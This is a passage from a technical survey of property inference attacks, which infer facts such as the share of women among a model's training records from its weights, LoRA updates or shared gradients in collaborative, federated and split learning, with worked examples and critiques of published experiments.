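The result for race is less impressive than it looks because one of the two training sets contained no white people. When Suri and Evans compared a training set that was 50% white with sets at other percentages, the meta-classifier barely beat guessing except at 0% and 100%. On this data set, it could detect when a group made up all or none of the training set, but could infer little else about the group's share.

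The X-ray models from the same study leaked more. The attacker had a substantial advantage even when the share of female patients was close to one half. The attacker also distinguished a 30% share from 50% more accurately than a 70% share from 50%. The distance between two proportions is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker can tell them apart.

Berthold extended the attack from two options to as many as twenty ranges for the proportion, to make its answer more informative. With four ranges, mistaking 0–25% women for 76–100% is worse than mistaking it for 26–50%, but training an ordinary classifier penalizes both errors equally. One of Berthold's solutions is to train the meta-classifier to predict the midpoint of the range, such as 0.125 or 0.375, so that training penalizes larger errors more.

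### Convolutional networks and the size of the target

Networks that process images usually contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The filters in a layer are interchangeable, like neurons, but the positions inside a filter aren't, because its top-left weight always applies to the top-left pixel of a patch. Suri and Evans adapted the set-based meta-classifier by giving φ one whole filter at a time. A layer with 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels over 6 input channels becomes a set of 16 lists, each with 150 numbers. They attacked networks with up to eight layers this way.

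In *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo (2021) asked whether larger models leak more about their training data. They expected so, because a model with more parameters can retain more. They designed nine convolutional networks of different sizes to decide whether a person's mouth is open in a photograph. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The property to infer was whether at least 70% of the training pictures showed men.

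For each of the nine designs, 1,800 shadow models were trained on 2,000 pictures each. Half of the training sets had the property, with the share of men drawn at random above or below 70%. The attack used flattened weights rather than a set-based representation. The meta-classifier was trained on 1,500 of the models, tuned on 100 and tested on the remaining 200. The reported results are medians over 30 repeats of this training.

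Accuracy ranged from 56% to 80% across designs and was below 67% for most. Parisot and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and the number of parameters. They concluded that every design leaked, but with 200 test models, guessing alone has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the 56% could be due to chance.

These accuracies are not comparable with Ganju and colleagues' 97%, because some of the training sets here had shares of men just above or just below 70%. Hardly any attack could distinguish 69% from 71%.

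The experiment also can't rule out that larger models leak more, because a flattened attack gets harder to train as the target grows and might fail to extract the extra information. The first layer of the meta-classifier had ten neurons, each with one weight for every parameter of the target. A target with 88,000 parameters therefore required 880,000 first-layer weights, which the attacker had to fit with 1,500 examples. A set-based attack on the same nine designs would be a fairer test.

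The number of parameters is also an odd measure of complexity for these networks, because a shallower network can have more of them. If the convolutions use no padding, the design with all nine layers has about 88,000 parameters. Removing its last two convolutional layers and the pooling layers that shrink the image after them would raise the total to about 660,000, because the first fully connected layer would receive a much larger image.

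Parisot and colleagues also ran the attack on parts of each network. For most designs, the attack worked at least as well with only the weights of the fully connected layers as with all the weights, so the leak seems to come mainly from those layers. They connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer and hold more than 80% of the parameters in the full design.

They see the result as a problem under European data-protection law, which limits the use of personal data to what a task requires, because a mouth detector doesn't need whole faces. Cropping the pictures might help, but they warn that other parts of a face can also reveal a person's gender.

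### Meta-classifiers become a research field

Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks on the weights of other networks for purposes other than attacks. They call this weight-space learning. One aim is to predict a model's accuracy without running it. Another is to identify the data an undocumented model was trained on, which is the same problem as property inference. *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) cites an estimate that documentation is missing or incomplete for about 23% of the models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

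Many of these newer networks handle neuron order exactly. They process each weight together with the vector for the neuron it comes from, then add up the results:

hᵢ = Σⱼ ψ(wᵢⱼ, hⱼ),

where hⱼ describes neuron j in the previous layer and ψ is a small network. Reordering that layer only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so φ's problem with the output neuron disappears. A layer like this is equivariant, meaning that if the input neurons change places, the vectors that describe them change places in the same way and nothing else happens. Adding up the vectors at the end gives an invariant answer, one that doesn't depend on the order at all. Some designs treat the neurons as the nodes of a graph and the weights as its links, a version of the idea that Ganju had tried in 2018.

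Dayan and colleagues proved that forcing a meta-classifier to ignore neuron order hardly limits the information it can use from fully connected networks. The main equivariant designs can all approximate the same set of functions, apart from one based on attention, which matches the others if no two neurons in a hidden layer have exactly the same bias. This condition is mild because random initialisation and training almost never produce exactly equal biases. Distinct biases make it possible to tell neurons apart without using their positions. Under this condition, the designs can approximate any continuous function of the weights that ignores neuron order, to any accuracy, within a bounded region.

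In property inference, the choice among these designs therefore affects how easily the attacker can train the meta-classifier, but not what it could compute in principle. The theorem doesn't establish how many shadow models the training takes. No meta-classifier can recover a property that had no effect on the weights. Dayan and colleagues also used their theory to improve networks that edit other models, by up to 34% over the previous best, but an attacker only needs to guess a property, which doesn't require editing weights.

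### Fine-tuning updates and their own symmetry

Most people who share a model today fine-tuned a public base model rather than training one from scratch. All fine-tuned versions of a base model start with its neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning mostly preserves that order. The attacker can start the shadow models from the same base, so neurons at the same position in the target and shadow models largely correspond.

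A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) creates a different ambiguity. Instead of changing a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns directly, the trainer leaves it fixed and learns two thin matrices, U and V, with r columns each. The fine-tuned weights are

W + U Vᵀ.

With n = m = 4,096 and r = 8, the two thin matrices together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. People often share only U and V, since anyone with the base model can add the update.

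Only the product U Vᵀ affects the model. For any invertible r × r matrix R, replacing U with U R and V with V (R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged, because R and its inverse cancel. For example, if r = 1, U = (2, 4) and V = (3, 1), doubling U to (4, 8) and halving V to (1.5, 0.5) gives the same update, with rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Infinitely many pairs U and V therefore give the same update, whereas the neurons in a hidden layer can be ordered in only finitely many ways.

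*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compared five classifiers that take these updates as input. The simplest flattens U and V. A second rotates them to match a template as closely as possible before flattening them. A third uses only the singular values of the product U Vᵀ, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its r main directions. A fourth flattens the full product, which removes the ambiguity but produces a very long list of numbers.

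Their own design, GL-net, gets the same benefit more cheaply. It multiplies U and V by learned matrices Φ and Ψ that shrink them to about 32 rows each, and then takes the product

(Φ U)(Ψ V)ᵀ = Φ U Vᵀ Ψᵀ.

R cancels as before, and the result is only a 32 × 32 matrix, which an ordinary network can process.

They tested the classifiers on thousands of updates that they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3,900 times, each time on 21 pictures of a single celebrity, and the classifier had to infer five yes-or-no attributes of the person, such as facial hair. They also fine-tuned it 2,046 times on different subsets of ten image classes. The classifier had to identify which classes were in the training data and, in a separate test, how many different images the data contained. Finally, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2 on science questions 2,000 times,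 leaving out a random selection of 19 data sources each time, and tried to infer which sources remained. The table gives accuracy in percent on updates that the classifier had not trained on.

| Classifier | Celebrity's attributes | Image classes present | Number of images | Text sources present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and V flattened | 72.4 | 49.6 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| U and V rotated to a template | 87.2 | 87.8 | 35.2 | 55.0 |
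| Singular values | 77.3 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| Product flattened | 89.1 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| GL-net | 91.3 | 90.4 | 46.8 | 60.5 |

Flattening U and V fails almost completely. Its 72.4% on celebrities is probably the score for always giving the more common answer, because the result didn't vary between runs and the classifier did no better on its own training data. GL-net's 91.3% should therefore be compared with 72.4% rather than 50%. Flattening the product works nearly as well as GL-net, even though it takes no account of neuron order. Putterman and colleagues take this as a sign that neuron order matters much less for fine-tuned models.

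The celebrity test is the most worrying for individuals because all the training pictures show the same person, much as in the exception Domingo-Ferrer allowed.

Singular values do badly at identifying the classes but give by far the best count of the images. GL-net seems to count by identifying which classes are present and adding them up. With 90.4% accuracy on each of ten classes, that strategy would give the right total about 47% of the time, almost exactly what GL-net achieved. Singular values apparently reflect the number of images more directly, probably because the update's overall strength varies with the amount of data.

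The language-model result is much weaker. The best classifier reached 62.5%, even though each source was either included in full or left out entirely. The same updates predicted the fine-tuned model's score on a science test with an R² of about 0.98 (1 is perfect), so the weights contained readable information, but little that identified the sources. Putterman and colleagues suggest that this is linked to the difficulty of membership inference on language models.

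An attacker may not know which r the trainer used, but GL-net trained on updates with r = 4 still worked on most other values up to 32, though its performance dropped at r = 1. GL-net takes at most seconds to process updates for models with up to 175 billion parameters. The attacker's main work would be fine-tuning thousands of shadow models from the right base model.

### What probes can and cannot detect

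Another way to avoid reading every weight is to test a weight matrix W with a few input vectors. In weight-space learning, these vectors are called probes, and training selects the most informative ones. For each probe p, the classifier receives the response W p instead of W. ProbeX, a method from 2025, probes a single layer of the model, which makes it practical for large networks.

Heo and colleagues proved that responses of this kind can miss differences between models, because some different matrices give identical responses when there are fewer probes than columns. For instance, with the single probe p = (1, 1), the one-row matrices (2, 1) and (3, 0) both give 3. Multiplying each response by the transposed matrix, to get Wᵀ W p, distinguishes them by giving (6, 3) and (9, 0). This second-order response reflects how the matrix's columns relate to one another. Their method, MVProbe, combines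 direct and second-order responses for both rows and columns.

The tests used image classifiers, each fine-tuned from one of four base models on 50 classes chosen at random from 100. The task was to identify which classes a classifier had been fine-tuned on, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The comparison included StatNN, which uses only summary statistics of the weights, such as their mean and variance. The table shows percentage accuracy at the best layer for each base model.

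| Method | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 55.2 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 55.7 |
| ProbeX | 81.6 | 88.1 | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| MVProbe, direct row responses only | 90.4 | 89.1 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| MVProbe, all responses | 92.2 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |

The theorem explains only part of the improvement. On ResNet, MVProbe achieved most of its gain over ProbeX using only direct row responses, so that part of the gain must come from other changes, such as rescaling each model's responses to a common range. On the other three base models, the additional responses account for most of the gain. MVProbe's accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of layer. Averaged over layers, it was between 63% and 74%.

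The difference was far larger when the task was to identify which of 1,000 image classes a Stable Diffusion update came from, with only five models per class. ProbeX was right 35.8% of the time and MVProbe 97.9%. With 200 classes and 25 models per class, both methods exceeded 98%, so the weakness of direct responses may only become serious when there are many classes and few examples of each.

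## Gradients in two-party collaborative learning

The attacks on support vector machines and network weights start from a finished model. When two parties train a model together, like the two hospitals that jointly predict length of stay, each also sees how the other's data change the model during training. The parties never exchange records, which is the main privacy appeal of this arrangement, but Melis and colleagues showed in 2018 that the updates they do exchange reveal facts about the records, including facts unrelated to the prediction task.

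The attacker is one of the two parties and, in every round of training, sees the gradient that the other party computed on a single batch of records. The attack needs labelled auxiliary records and one ordinary classifier, but no shadow models. The classifier labels one batch at a time, so the attacker infers a property of a single batch of training records unless they average the scores of many batches.

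### How one party obtains the other's gradient

A server holds the model's parameters, θ. Each round has four steps.

1. Both parties download θ.
2. Each party picks a batch of its own records and computes the gradient of the loss, which is the model's average error on that batch.
3. Both parties send their gradients, g_A and g_B, to the server.
4. The server adds the gradients and moves the parameters a small step η in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, so θ_new = θ_old − η(g_A + g_B).

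If A is the attacker, A knows everything in this equation except g_B and can solve for it:

g_B = (θ_old − θ_new) / η − g_A.

For example, if a parameter falls from 2.00 to 1.97 and η is 0.01, the two gradients add up to 3. If A sent 1, B must have sent 2. A can learn this while following the protocol. With more than two participants, the same subtraction gives only the sum of everyone else's gradients.

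### Why a gradient carries data

A layer of a neural network takes a list of features, h, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. During training, the program works backwards from the loss and computes an error δ for each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is then

∂L/∂W = δ hᵀ.

The gradient for each weight is the error of the output that the weight contributes to, multiplied by the weight's input feature. Anyone who sees the gradient therefore sees the features, scaled by the errors.

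A layer with one output and two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let the hospitals' model predict

days = 2 × severity + 0 × tablets,

where "tablets" is 1 if the patient takes iron tablets and 0 otherwise. With half the squared error as the loss, δ is the predicted stay minus the actual stay. The following patients are invented.

| Batch | Severity | Tablets | Predicted days | Actual days | Error δ | Gradient for the two weights |
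|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | (−2, −1) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 | (−2, 0) |

The average gradient is (−1.5, −1) for batch 1 and (−1.5, 0) for batch 2. The model makes the same predictions and errors on both batches, so an attacker could not tell them apart from its outputs, but can from the second number in the gradient. If women in this region take iron tablets more often than men, the attacker has evidence that batch 1 contains more women.

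The evidence depends on the model's prediction errors. If one patient in batch 1 had stayed a day less than predicted instead of a day more, the two errors would have opposite signs, and the second number would average to 0, as in batch 2. If the model predicted every stay perfectly, the gradient would be zero and would reveal nothing.

In deeper layers, h is what the earlier layers computed from the raw input. Melis and colleagues plotted these features for a network that classifies faces by gender. The photos clustered by whether the person was Black in the lower layers, and by gender only near the top. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to separate people by race although the task didn't require it. The plots alone don't establish this, because lower layers hold a lightly processed copy of the photo and could pass on skin colour without having learned anything about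 race. In either case, the features help an attacker infer race.

### Word embeddings name the words in a batch

Text models leak in an even simpler way, through their first layer, which is a table of embeddings with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The model uses only the rows for the words in a text, so only those rows get a nonzero gradient. If the vocabulary is "baby, knee, pain, skin" and the batch contains only "knee pain", the second and third rows of the gradient are nonzero and the other two are all zeros. The attacker can tell which words the batch contains, but not their order or which text each came from.

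Melis and colleagues tested this on 17,938 Yelp reviews of ten types of medical specialist. The joint model predicted a review's star rating, and the attacker tried to infer which type of specialist a batch of reviews was about. A logistic regression (a classifier that adds up a weight for each word) had an almost perfect AUC. The AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random batch with the property higher than a random batch without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

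Most of the words with the largest weights were obvious, such as "knee" and "shoulder" for orthopaedists. But the list for radiologists included "SimonMed" and the one for urologists included "Edgepark", which are both American companies. Such clues work because the attacker's reviews and the target's came from the same collection. An attacker with reviews from another country would lack them.

The same word lists allow membership inference. If every word of a particular review appears in a batch, the attacker guesses that the review was in it. The attack never missed a review that was in the batch. With batches of 32, 92% of the positive guesses were right, but with batches of 512 only 62% were, because a large batch contains so many words that other reviews match by chance.

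### The batch property classifier

The gradients of other layers are harder to read, so the attacker trains a classifier to interpret them.

1. In each round, the attacker computes gradients on the current snapshot of the joint model for two auxiliary batches, one with the property and one without.
2. The attacker shortens each gradient by max pooling, which means cutting it into equal stretches and keeping the largest number in each. With stretches of three, (0.1, −0.4, 0.3, 0.0, 0.2, −0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.2).
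3. After enough rounds, the attacker trains a random forest on the labelled gradients. This is a collection of decision trees, here 50, each built from a random part of the data. Together they give a score between 0 and 1.
4. The attacker pools the other party's gradient in the same way and feeds it to the forest.

Training the classifier on an ordinary processor took less than a minute on average. Interchangeable neurons are not a problem here because both parties compute their gradients on the same model, so a given position always refers to the same weight in the attacker's gradients and the target's.

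The auxiliary data can be hard to get. Photos labelled by gender are easy to find, but an attacker who wants to know whether a particular person appears in the other party's photos needs other photos of that person. The auxiliary data must also include the correct answers for the joint model's task, because the gradient of the loss depends on them. Melis and colleagues mention this requirement only for the active version of their attack, but step 1 can't work without it.

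### What the attack recovered from faces and reviews

The main experiment used 13,233 photos from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild, which Melis and colleagues divided evenly between the attacker and the target. They tried sixteen combinations of a task and a property, such as inferring whether people wore sunglasses from the training of a gender classifier. In half of the target's batches, every photo had the property, and in the other half none did. The attack's AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0, even though the correlation between task and property was never stronger than 0.16.

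| Property | Tasks of the joint model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | gender, smile, age, eyewear | 1.0 for all four |
| Sunglasses | gender, smile, race, hair | 1.0 for all four |
| Eyeglasses | gender, smile, race, hair | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Asian | gender, smile, age, eyewear | 0.91 to 0.97 |

The attack's success depended more on the property than on the task. Sunglasses cover a large part of the face and change more pixels than ordinary glasses do. This fits the explanation that features of the input pass into the gradient regardless of the model's task.

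Batches are unusually easy to tell apart when all or none of their examples have the property, so the researchers also tested mixed batches. They trained a gender classifier on photos of 100 celebrities and tested whether the attacker could detect a particular person. For three of the five people tested, the AUC was above 0.8 when half the photos in a batch showed that person, and it approached 1 when the share was higher.

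Authorship of written text was easier to infer. The joint model predicted star ratings from the reviews of ten prolific Yelp users. The AUC for identifying each user as the author was above 0.95, even when that user had written only 30% of the reviews in the batch.

In these mixed tests, the attacker still compares batches that contain the property with batches that lack it entirely. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) calls this "property existence" and treats it as the special case of property inference in which one of the two candidate proportions is zero. This is easier than inferring whether 30% or 70% of a hospital's patients are women.

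The face experiment also weakens Domingo-Ferrer's argument that property inference reveals little about individuals. The property is that a certain person appears in someone else's photos. That person may not be participating in the training and may not know about it.

An attacker who scores every round can also learn when a property appears. Melis and colleagues trained a model for 2,500 rounds to detect young adults in photos of one to three people. Photos in which everyone was the same gender were in the target's batches from round 500 to round 1,500, and the attacker's scores rose and fell accordingly. In another test, two people took turns appearing in the target's photos. The classifier for each person gave its highest scores in the rounds when that person appeared, while a classifier for a third person, who never appeared, gave low scores throughout. If a new face shows up just after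 the target returns from a trip, the attacker may be able to guess where the two met.

The attack works even when the model has not memorised its training data. In an experiment with 1,412 reviews written by students, the joint model learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones and did well on reviews it had not trained on. The attacker inferred the author's gender with an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs (passes through the data), or on the order of a hundred updates with twelve reviews in a batch.

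### Steering the joint model

So far, the attacker has only watched. An active attacker also sends updates that make the joint model more revealing. The attacker adds a second output to a local copy of the model, which predicts the property, and trains the copy on both tasks at once. Melis and colleagues give the combined loss as

L = α × L(main task) + (1 − α) × L(property).

The attacker sends the server the gradient of this loss for the shared parameters. Over many rounds, the joint model learns features that separate records with the property from those without it, and the other party's gradients become easier to classify. The attacker still sends updates of the right form at the right time. An active attack gives the attacker more control than a passive one. However, Khan and Michalas (2025) point out in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on a related kind of joint training,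 that passive attacks are harder to detect.

Melis and colleagues tested this on the gender classifier, with a target person whose data filled half of a single batch. They report that the AUC increased with α and describe α = 0 as the passive attack, but in their formula α = 1 gives the passive attack and α = 0 puts all the weight on the property. The two weights were probably swapped in print. If so, the setting they illustrate, α = 0.7, put 70% of the weight on the property. The increase in AUC would also make sense, since training harder on the property makes it easier to infer.

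### Fewer auxiliary records and more rounds

*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) later measured what the attacker needs, using the same basic method, with max pooling and 50 trees, on five data sets. The 16 records in each batch all had the same value of the property, and the attacker had 1,000 auxiliary records.

| Data | Task | Property | Correlation between them | AUC over many rounds |
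|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Income | Sex | −0.20 | 0.99 |
| Health records | Mortality risk | Sex | −0.11 | 0.83 |
| Speech | Emotion | Sex | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity photos | Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Other face photos | Age group | Ethnicity | −0.18 | 0.92 |

The result for cheekbones is the least surprising, because the task itself reveals much about the inferred property. The speech result is better evidence of unintended leakage, since emotion and sex were almost uncorrelated. On census data, an attacker with only 100 auxiliary records reached an AUC of 0.92. Leaving sex out of the model's inputs gave little protection, with an AUC above 0.99 either way, presumably because other columns, such as occupation, differ between women and men.

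Li and colleagues trained a new classifier for each round and combined the answers with Bayes' rule. If P(a) is the probability of property value a before the attack and P(a | gᵢ) is the probability after seeing the gradient from round i, the combined score over R rounds is

Σ log P(a | gᵢ) − (R − 1) log P(a).

Suppose both values of the property are equally likely at first and three rounds each give a probability of 0.7 for the same value. The odds become (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a probability of 0.93. This calculation treats the rounds as independent evidence. In the experiment, the attacker saw gradients of the same batch in every round, so the rounds shared that batch's peculiarities and the combined probability was probably overconfident. The reported AUCs are still valid, because they depend only on how the attack ranks the cases. But the experiment differs from ordinary training, where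 a party moves on to a new batch each round.

A single round gave the attacker less information later in training, which is consistent with the formula δ hᵀ because the errors δ shrink. When the attacker had only 100 auxiliary records, observing ten rounds was no better than observing five.

Larger batches made the attack more accurate, although they made membership inference on Yelp reviews less accurate. When all the records in a batch share the property, its effect on the average gradient stays the same while the differences between individual records average out. When only one record has the property, a larger batch dilutes that record's effect. Larger batches may therefore help a hospital hide a single unusual patient, but they don't help it hide that it treats only women.

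Li and colleagues also had the attacker estimate the proportion of records with the property by choosing one of six ranges, from 0% to 81–100%. With batches of 128, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.95. This test is the closest to the original question about the share of women among a hospital's patients, although it still covers only a single batch.

### Can a model learn only what its task requires?

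*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proved that an obvious remedy, training models whose features contain only the information needed for the task, conflicts with usefulness. The remedy is similar to the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the access it needs.

Let X be a person's record, Y the correct answer to the task, and Z the features that the person shares. Some leakage is unavoidable, because Y itself can reveal other facts. In a collection of face photos, for instance, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so a service that learns the label also learns something about gender. Stadler and colleagues therefore count only what Z adds. For any other attribute S, they compare an attacker who sees Z and Y with one who sees only Y:

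leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing S from Z and Y / chance of guessing S from Y).

Features satisfy least privilege with limit γ if this number is at most γ for every possible attribute. Usefulness is defined similarly, as the accuracy of predicting Y from Z divided by the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The theorem states that usefulness can't exceed γ.

Suppose a task has two equally common answers and the shared features raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. Accuracy rises by a factor of 1.6, so usefulness is log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68. Any limit on leakage that holds for all attributes must then allow an attacker's chance of success to rise by at least the same factor.

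The proof assumes that every answer has some chance of being correct for every input. This is reasonable for subjective labels, such as whether a face is smiling, because people disagree about them. Under this assumption, learning Y never rules out any input, so it doesn't reduce what Z can reveal. The conclusion can fail if the input determines the answer. For example, a service that needs to know only whether a number is even can receive just the word "even" or "odd", which gives it everything it needs and leaks nothing beyond the answer.

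The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not necessarily one that anybody cares about. The attribute in the proof is close to a unique label for each possible input. A factor of 1.6 could mean that the attacker's chance of identifying the exact input rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.6 in 1,000, and sex or race might not leak at all.

The experiments are more worrying because they use ordinary attributes. Stadler and colleagues trained models on face photos for twelve tasks and tried to infer the other attributes from each model's features. For every task, the features helped more with inferring at least one other attribute than with the task itself. When they trained a model to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead.

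They also repeated the attack of Melis and colleagues with gradients as the shared information, and again found at least one such attribute for every task. The theorem doesn't strictly cover gradients, because its proof requires Z to depend only on the input, and a training gradient also depends on the correct answer. Without that requirement, Z could simply be the correct answer, which would be useful and leak nothing more. The evidence for the trade-off with gradients therefore comes from the experiment, which covers one collection of photos.

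### Split learning

Since 2025, several surveys have extended the discussion to split learning, in which neither side holds the whole model. The client runs the first few layers on its own data and sends their outputs to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, which the client uses to update its layers. This suits phones and small clinics that can't train a large network alone. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes property inference in this setting as training a classifier on either the outputs or the gradients.

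They take their formula from an earlier experiment by Mao, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking*. In that experiment, a "guest" and a "host" hold different columns of the same records. The guest sends its layer outputs to the host, which has the labels and finishes the computation. Each tries to infer a yes-or-no property of the other's records. The property was age for the film and book ratings, and the presence of a certain patch for the images. The table shows approximate accuracy in percent without defences.

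| Attacker | What the attacker sees | Film ratings | Book ratings | Handwritten digits | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Guest's layer outputs | 80 | 79 | 94 | 87 |
| Guest | Gradients from the host | 80 | 78 | 57 | 53 |

Mao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of guessing. On the ratings data, accuracy fell to about 55% or less under the heaviest noise they added, so guessing probably scores about that. If so, the gradients leaked as much as the outputs for ratings, but very little for images. Returned gradients could well be less revealing than the weight gradients that Melis and colleagues used, because the host's features affect them only indirectly, through the rest of the network.

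A dishonest server can do more than a dishonest participant in ordinary collaborative learning, because the server controls the gradients that train the client's layers. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) introduced an attack in which the server sends false gradients that make the client's outputs easy to interpret, and used it to reconstruct records and infer arbitrary attributes. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which the server replaces its part of the model with a property classifier. This trains the client's layers to expose attributes such as an author's identity or political leaning.

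This resembles the active attack of Melis and colleagues with all the weight on the property. Its obvious weakness is that the client's model stops learning its real task. According to the survey, clients can detect the original false-gradient attack by checking how the gradients respond to deliberately mislabelled examples. Newer versions of that attack, which aim to reconstruct records, keep training on the real task to avoid attention.

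Most of this work concerns properties of a single input. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) propose *PrivTune*, a defence for fine-tuning language models. They list a meta-classifier trained on gradients among the attacks to guard against, but their example of a private attribute is whether an input comes from a female user. Shabbir and colleagues describe their goal as learning about the client's data set, but the formula they use also scores each record separately.

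A server that can label individual records can also easily estimate a proportion. Suppose it labels 80% of women's records and 80% of men's records correctly. If the true share of women is p, it will label a share q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of the records as women's, so p = (q − 0.2) / 0.6. If it labels 62% of a clinic's records as women's, it can estimate the true share at 70%. With thousands of records, the estimate would be precise even though one in five labels is wrong, provided that the error rates measured on the auxiliary data also hold for the clinic.

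## Gradients summed over many participants

With more than two parties, an attacker who subtracts their own gradient from the total gets only the sum of the others' gradients. If ten hospitals trained the length-of-stay model jointly, one hospital might learn that another treats mostly women, but not which one.

The rest of the attack is nearly the same. The attacker sees one summed update per round, holds auxiliary records labelled with the property, and trains the batch property classifier on simulated sums. The classifier classifies each round's sum separately, so its prediction applies to the training records that all the other participants used in that round.

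### How a sum dilutes the signal

In the earlier gradient example, the second number in the gradient was −1 for a batch of patients who took iron tablets and 0 for a batch of patients who didn't. Suppose K hospitals besides the attacker send gradients, and only one of them has the batch of patients who took tablets. The second number in the average of their K gradients is then −1/K, which is −0.1 for ten hospitals and −0.01 for a hundred.

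Division alone hides nothing, because the attacker can multiply by K again. The signal gets lost because the other hospitals' gradients also vary. Let s be the standard deviation of the second number from one batch to the next. Averaging K gradients shrinks this random variation to s/√K, but it shrinks the signal to 1/K, so the ratio of signal to variation is

(1/K) / (s/√K) = 1 / (s√K).

The table shows what this means for a single round if s = 0.5 and the variation follows a bell curve.

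| Hospitals besides the attacker | Signal | Random variation | Ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

If the attacker averages over R rounds with fresh batches, the ratio grows by a factor of √R, so 100 rounds against 100 hospitals are as good as one round against one hospital. But averaging only reduces variation that changes from round to round. If some other hospital always has unusual patients, its effect stays in the average, and the attacker may mistake it for the property.

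Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, proved a limit on how much a sum can reveal about one of N users. The main term for a single round is

(d/2) × log₂(N / (N − 1)) bits,

where d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. For large N, this falls roughly as 1/N. With 100 users it is only 0.007 bits per direction, but a gradient with 10,000 directions brings it to about 72 bits, and a yes-or-no property takes just one. The limit therefore doesn't rule out property inference. The proof also assumes that all users draw their data from the same distribution, which excludes the case where only one of them has the property. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) adds that the result concerns average leakage and guarantees nothing in the worst case.

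### Experiments with up to 30 participants

Melis and colleagues ran their attack with between 4 and 30 participants. They divided the data evenly but gave records with the property only to the attacker and the target, which makes the attack easier. Using face photos, they tried to infer from the training of a gender classifier whether people were Black, and from the training of a smile detector whether people wore sunglasses. Both attacks had an AUC of 1.0 with two parties and around 0.8 with 12, and the AUC fell further as more joined.

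With text, however, when the attacker tried to identify who wrote Yelp reviews, the AUC for some authors hardly fell even with 30 participants. Melis and colleagues attributed this to unusual combinations of words. The dilution formula suggests why that would matter. If only one participant uses a certain word, everyone else's gradient for that word's embedding is exactly zero, so their gradients add no random variation to hide the signal.

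In these tests, every participant sent a gradient after each batch. Many real systems use federated averaging, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on all of their own records before sending it back. The server then averages the copies, weighted by the number of records:

θ_new = Σ (nₖ / n) θₖ,

where participant k has nₖ of the n records and returns the parameters θₖ. The attacker now sees an average over participants of changes that each participant has already accumulated over many batches. To make training examples, the attacker has to simulate whole rounds, some with a pretend participant who has the property and some without. In return, the answer concerns participants' entire data sets, which is closer to what a rival hospital would want to know.

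Melis and colleagues used this set-up, with three and five participants, to detect whether a particular person appeared in anyone's photos. In eight trials, that person was in 80% of one participant's photos, and in eight control trials the person was in nobody's. For two of the four people tested, the attacker's scores were much higher when the person was present, but the attack failed for the other two. Those two were apparently the same people for whom the AUC had stayed below 0.8 in the two-party test with half-and-half batches. Melis and colleagues suggest that inference fails when the joint model doesn't separate the relevant features internally. The experiment is weak evidence for attacks on federated averaging because it tested only four people and used at most five participants, and especially because the person was in 80% of the target's photos.

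### Whose data have the property?

An attacker who correctly infers a property may still not know which participant has the records, or whether one participant has all of them. This matters for the single-owner data sets that Domingo-Ferrer treats as an exception, because property inference threatens the owner mainly if the attacker can link the property to that owner.

Outside knowledge can help the attacker work out which participant the data came from. If the attacker learns that a certain person appears in the photos and knows the participants' social networks, there may be only one plausible candidate. Timing can help too. Melis and colleagues had a new participant, whose photos showed a particular person, join the training at round 250. The attacker's score for that person rose from about 0 to almost 1 right after.

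They also argue that some leaks do harm even if the attacker can't tell which participant they came from. For example, evidence that two people appear together in someone's photos can expose their relationship.

### Secure aggregation

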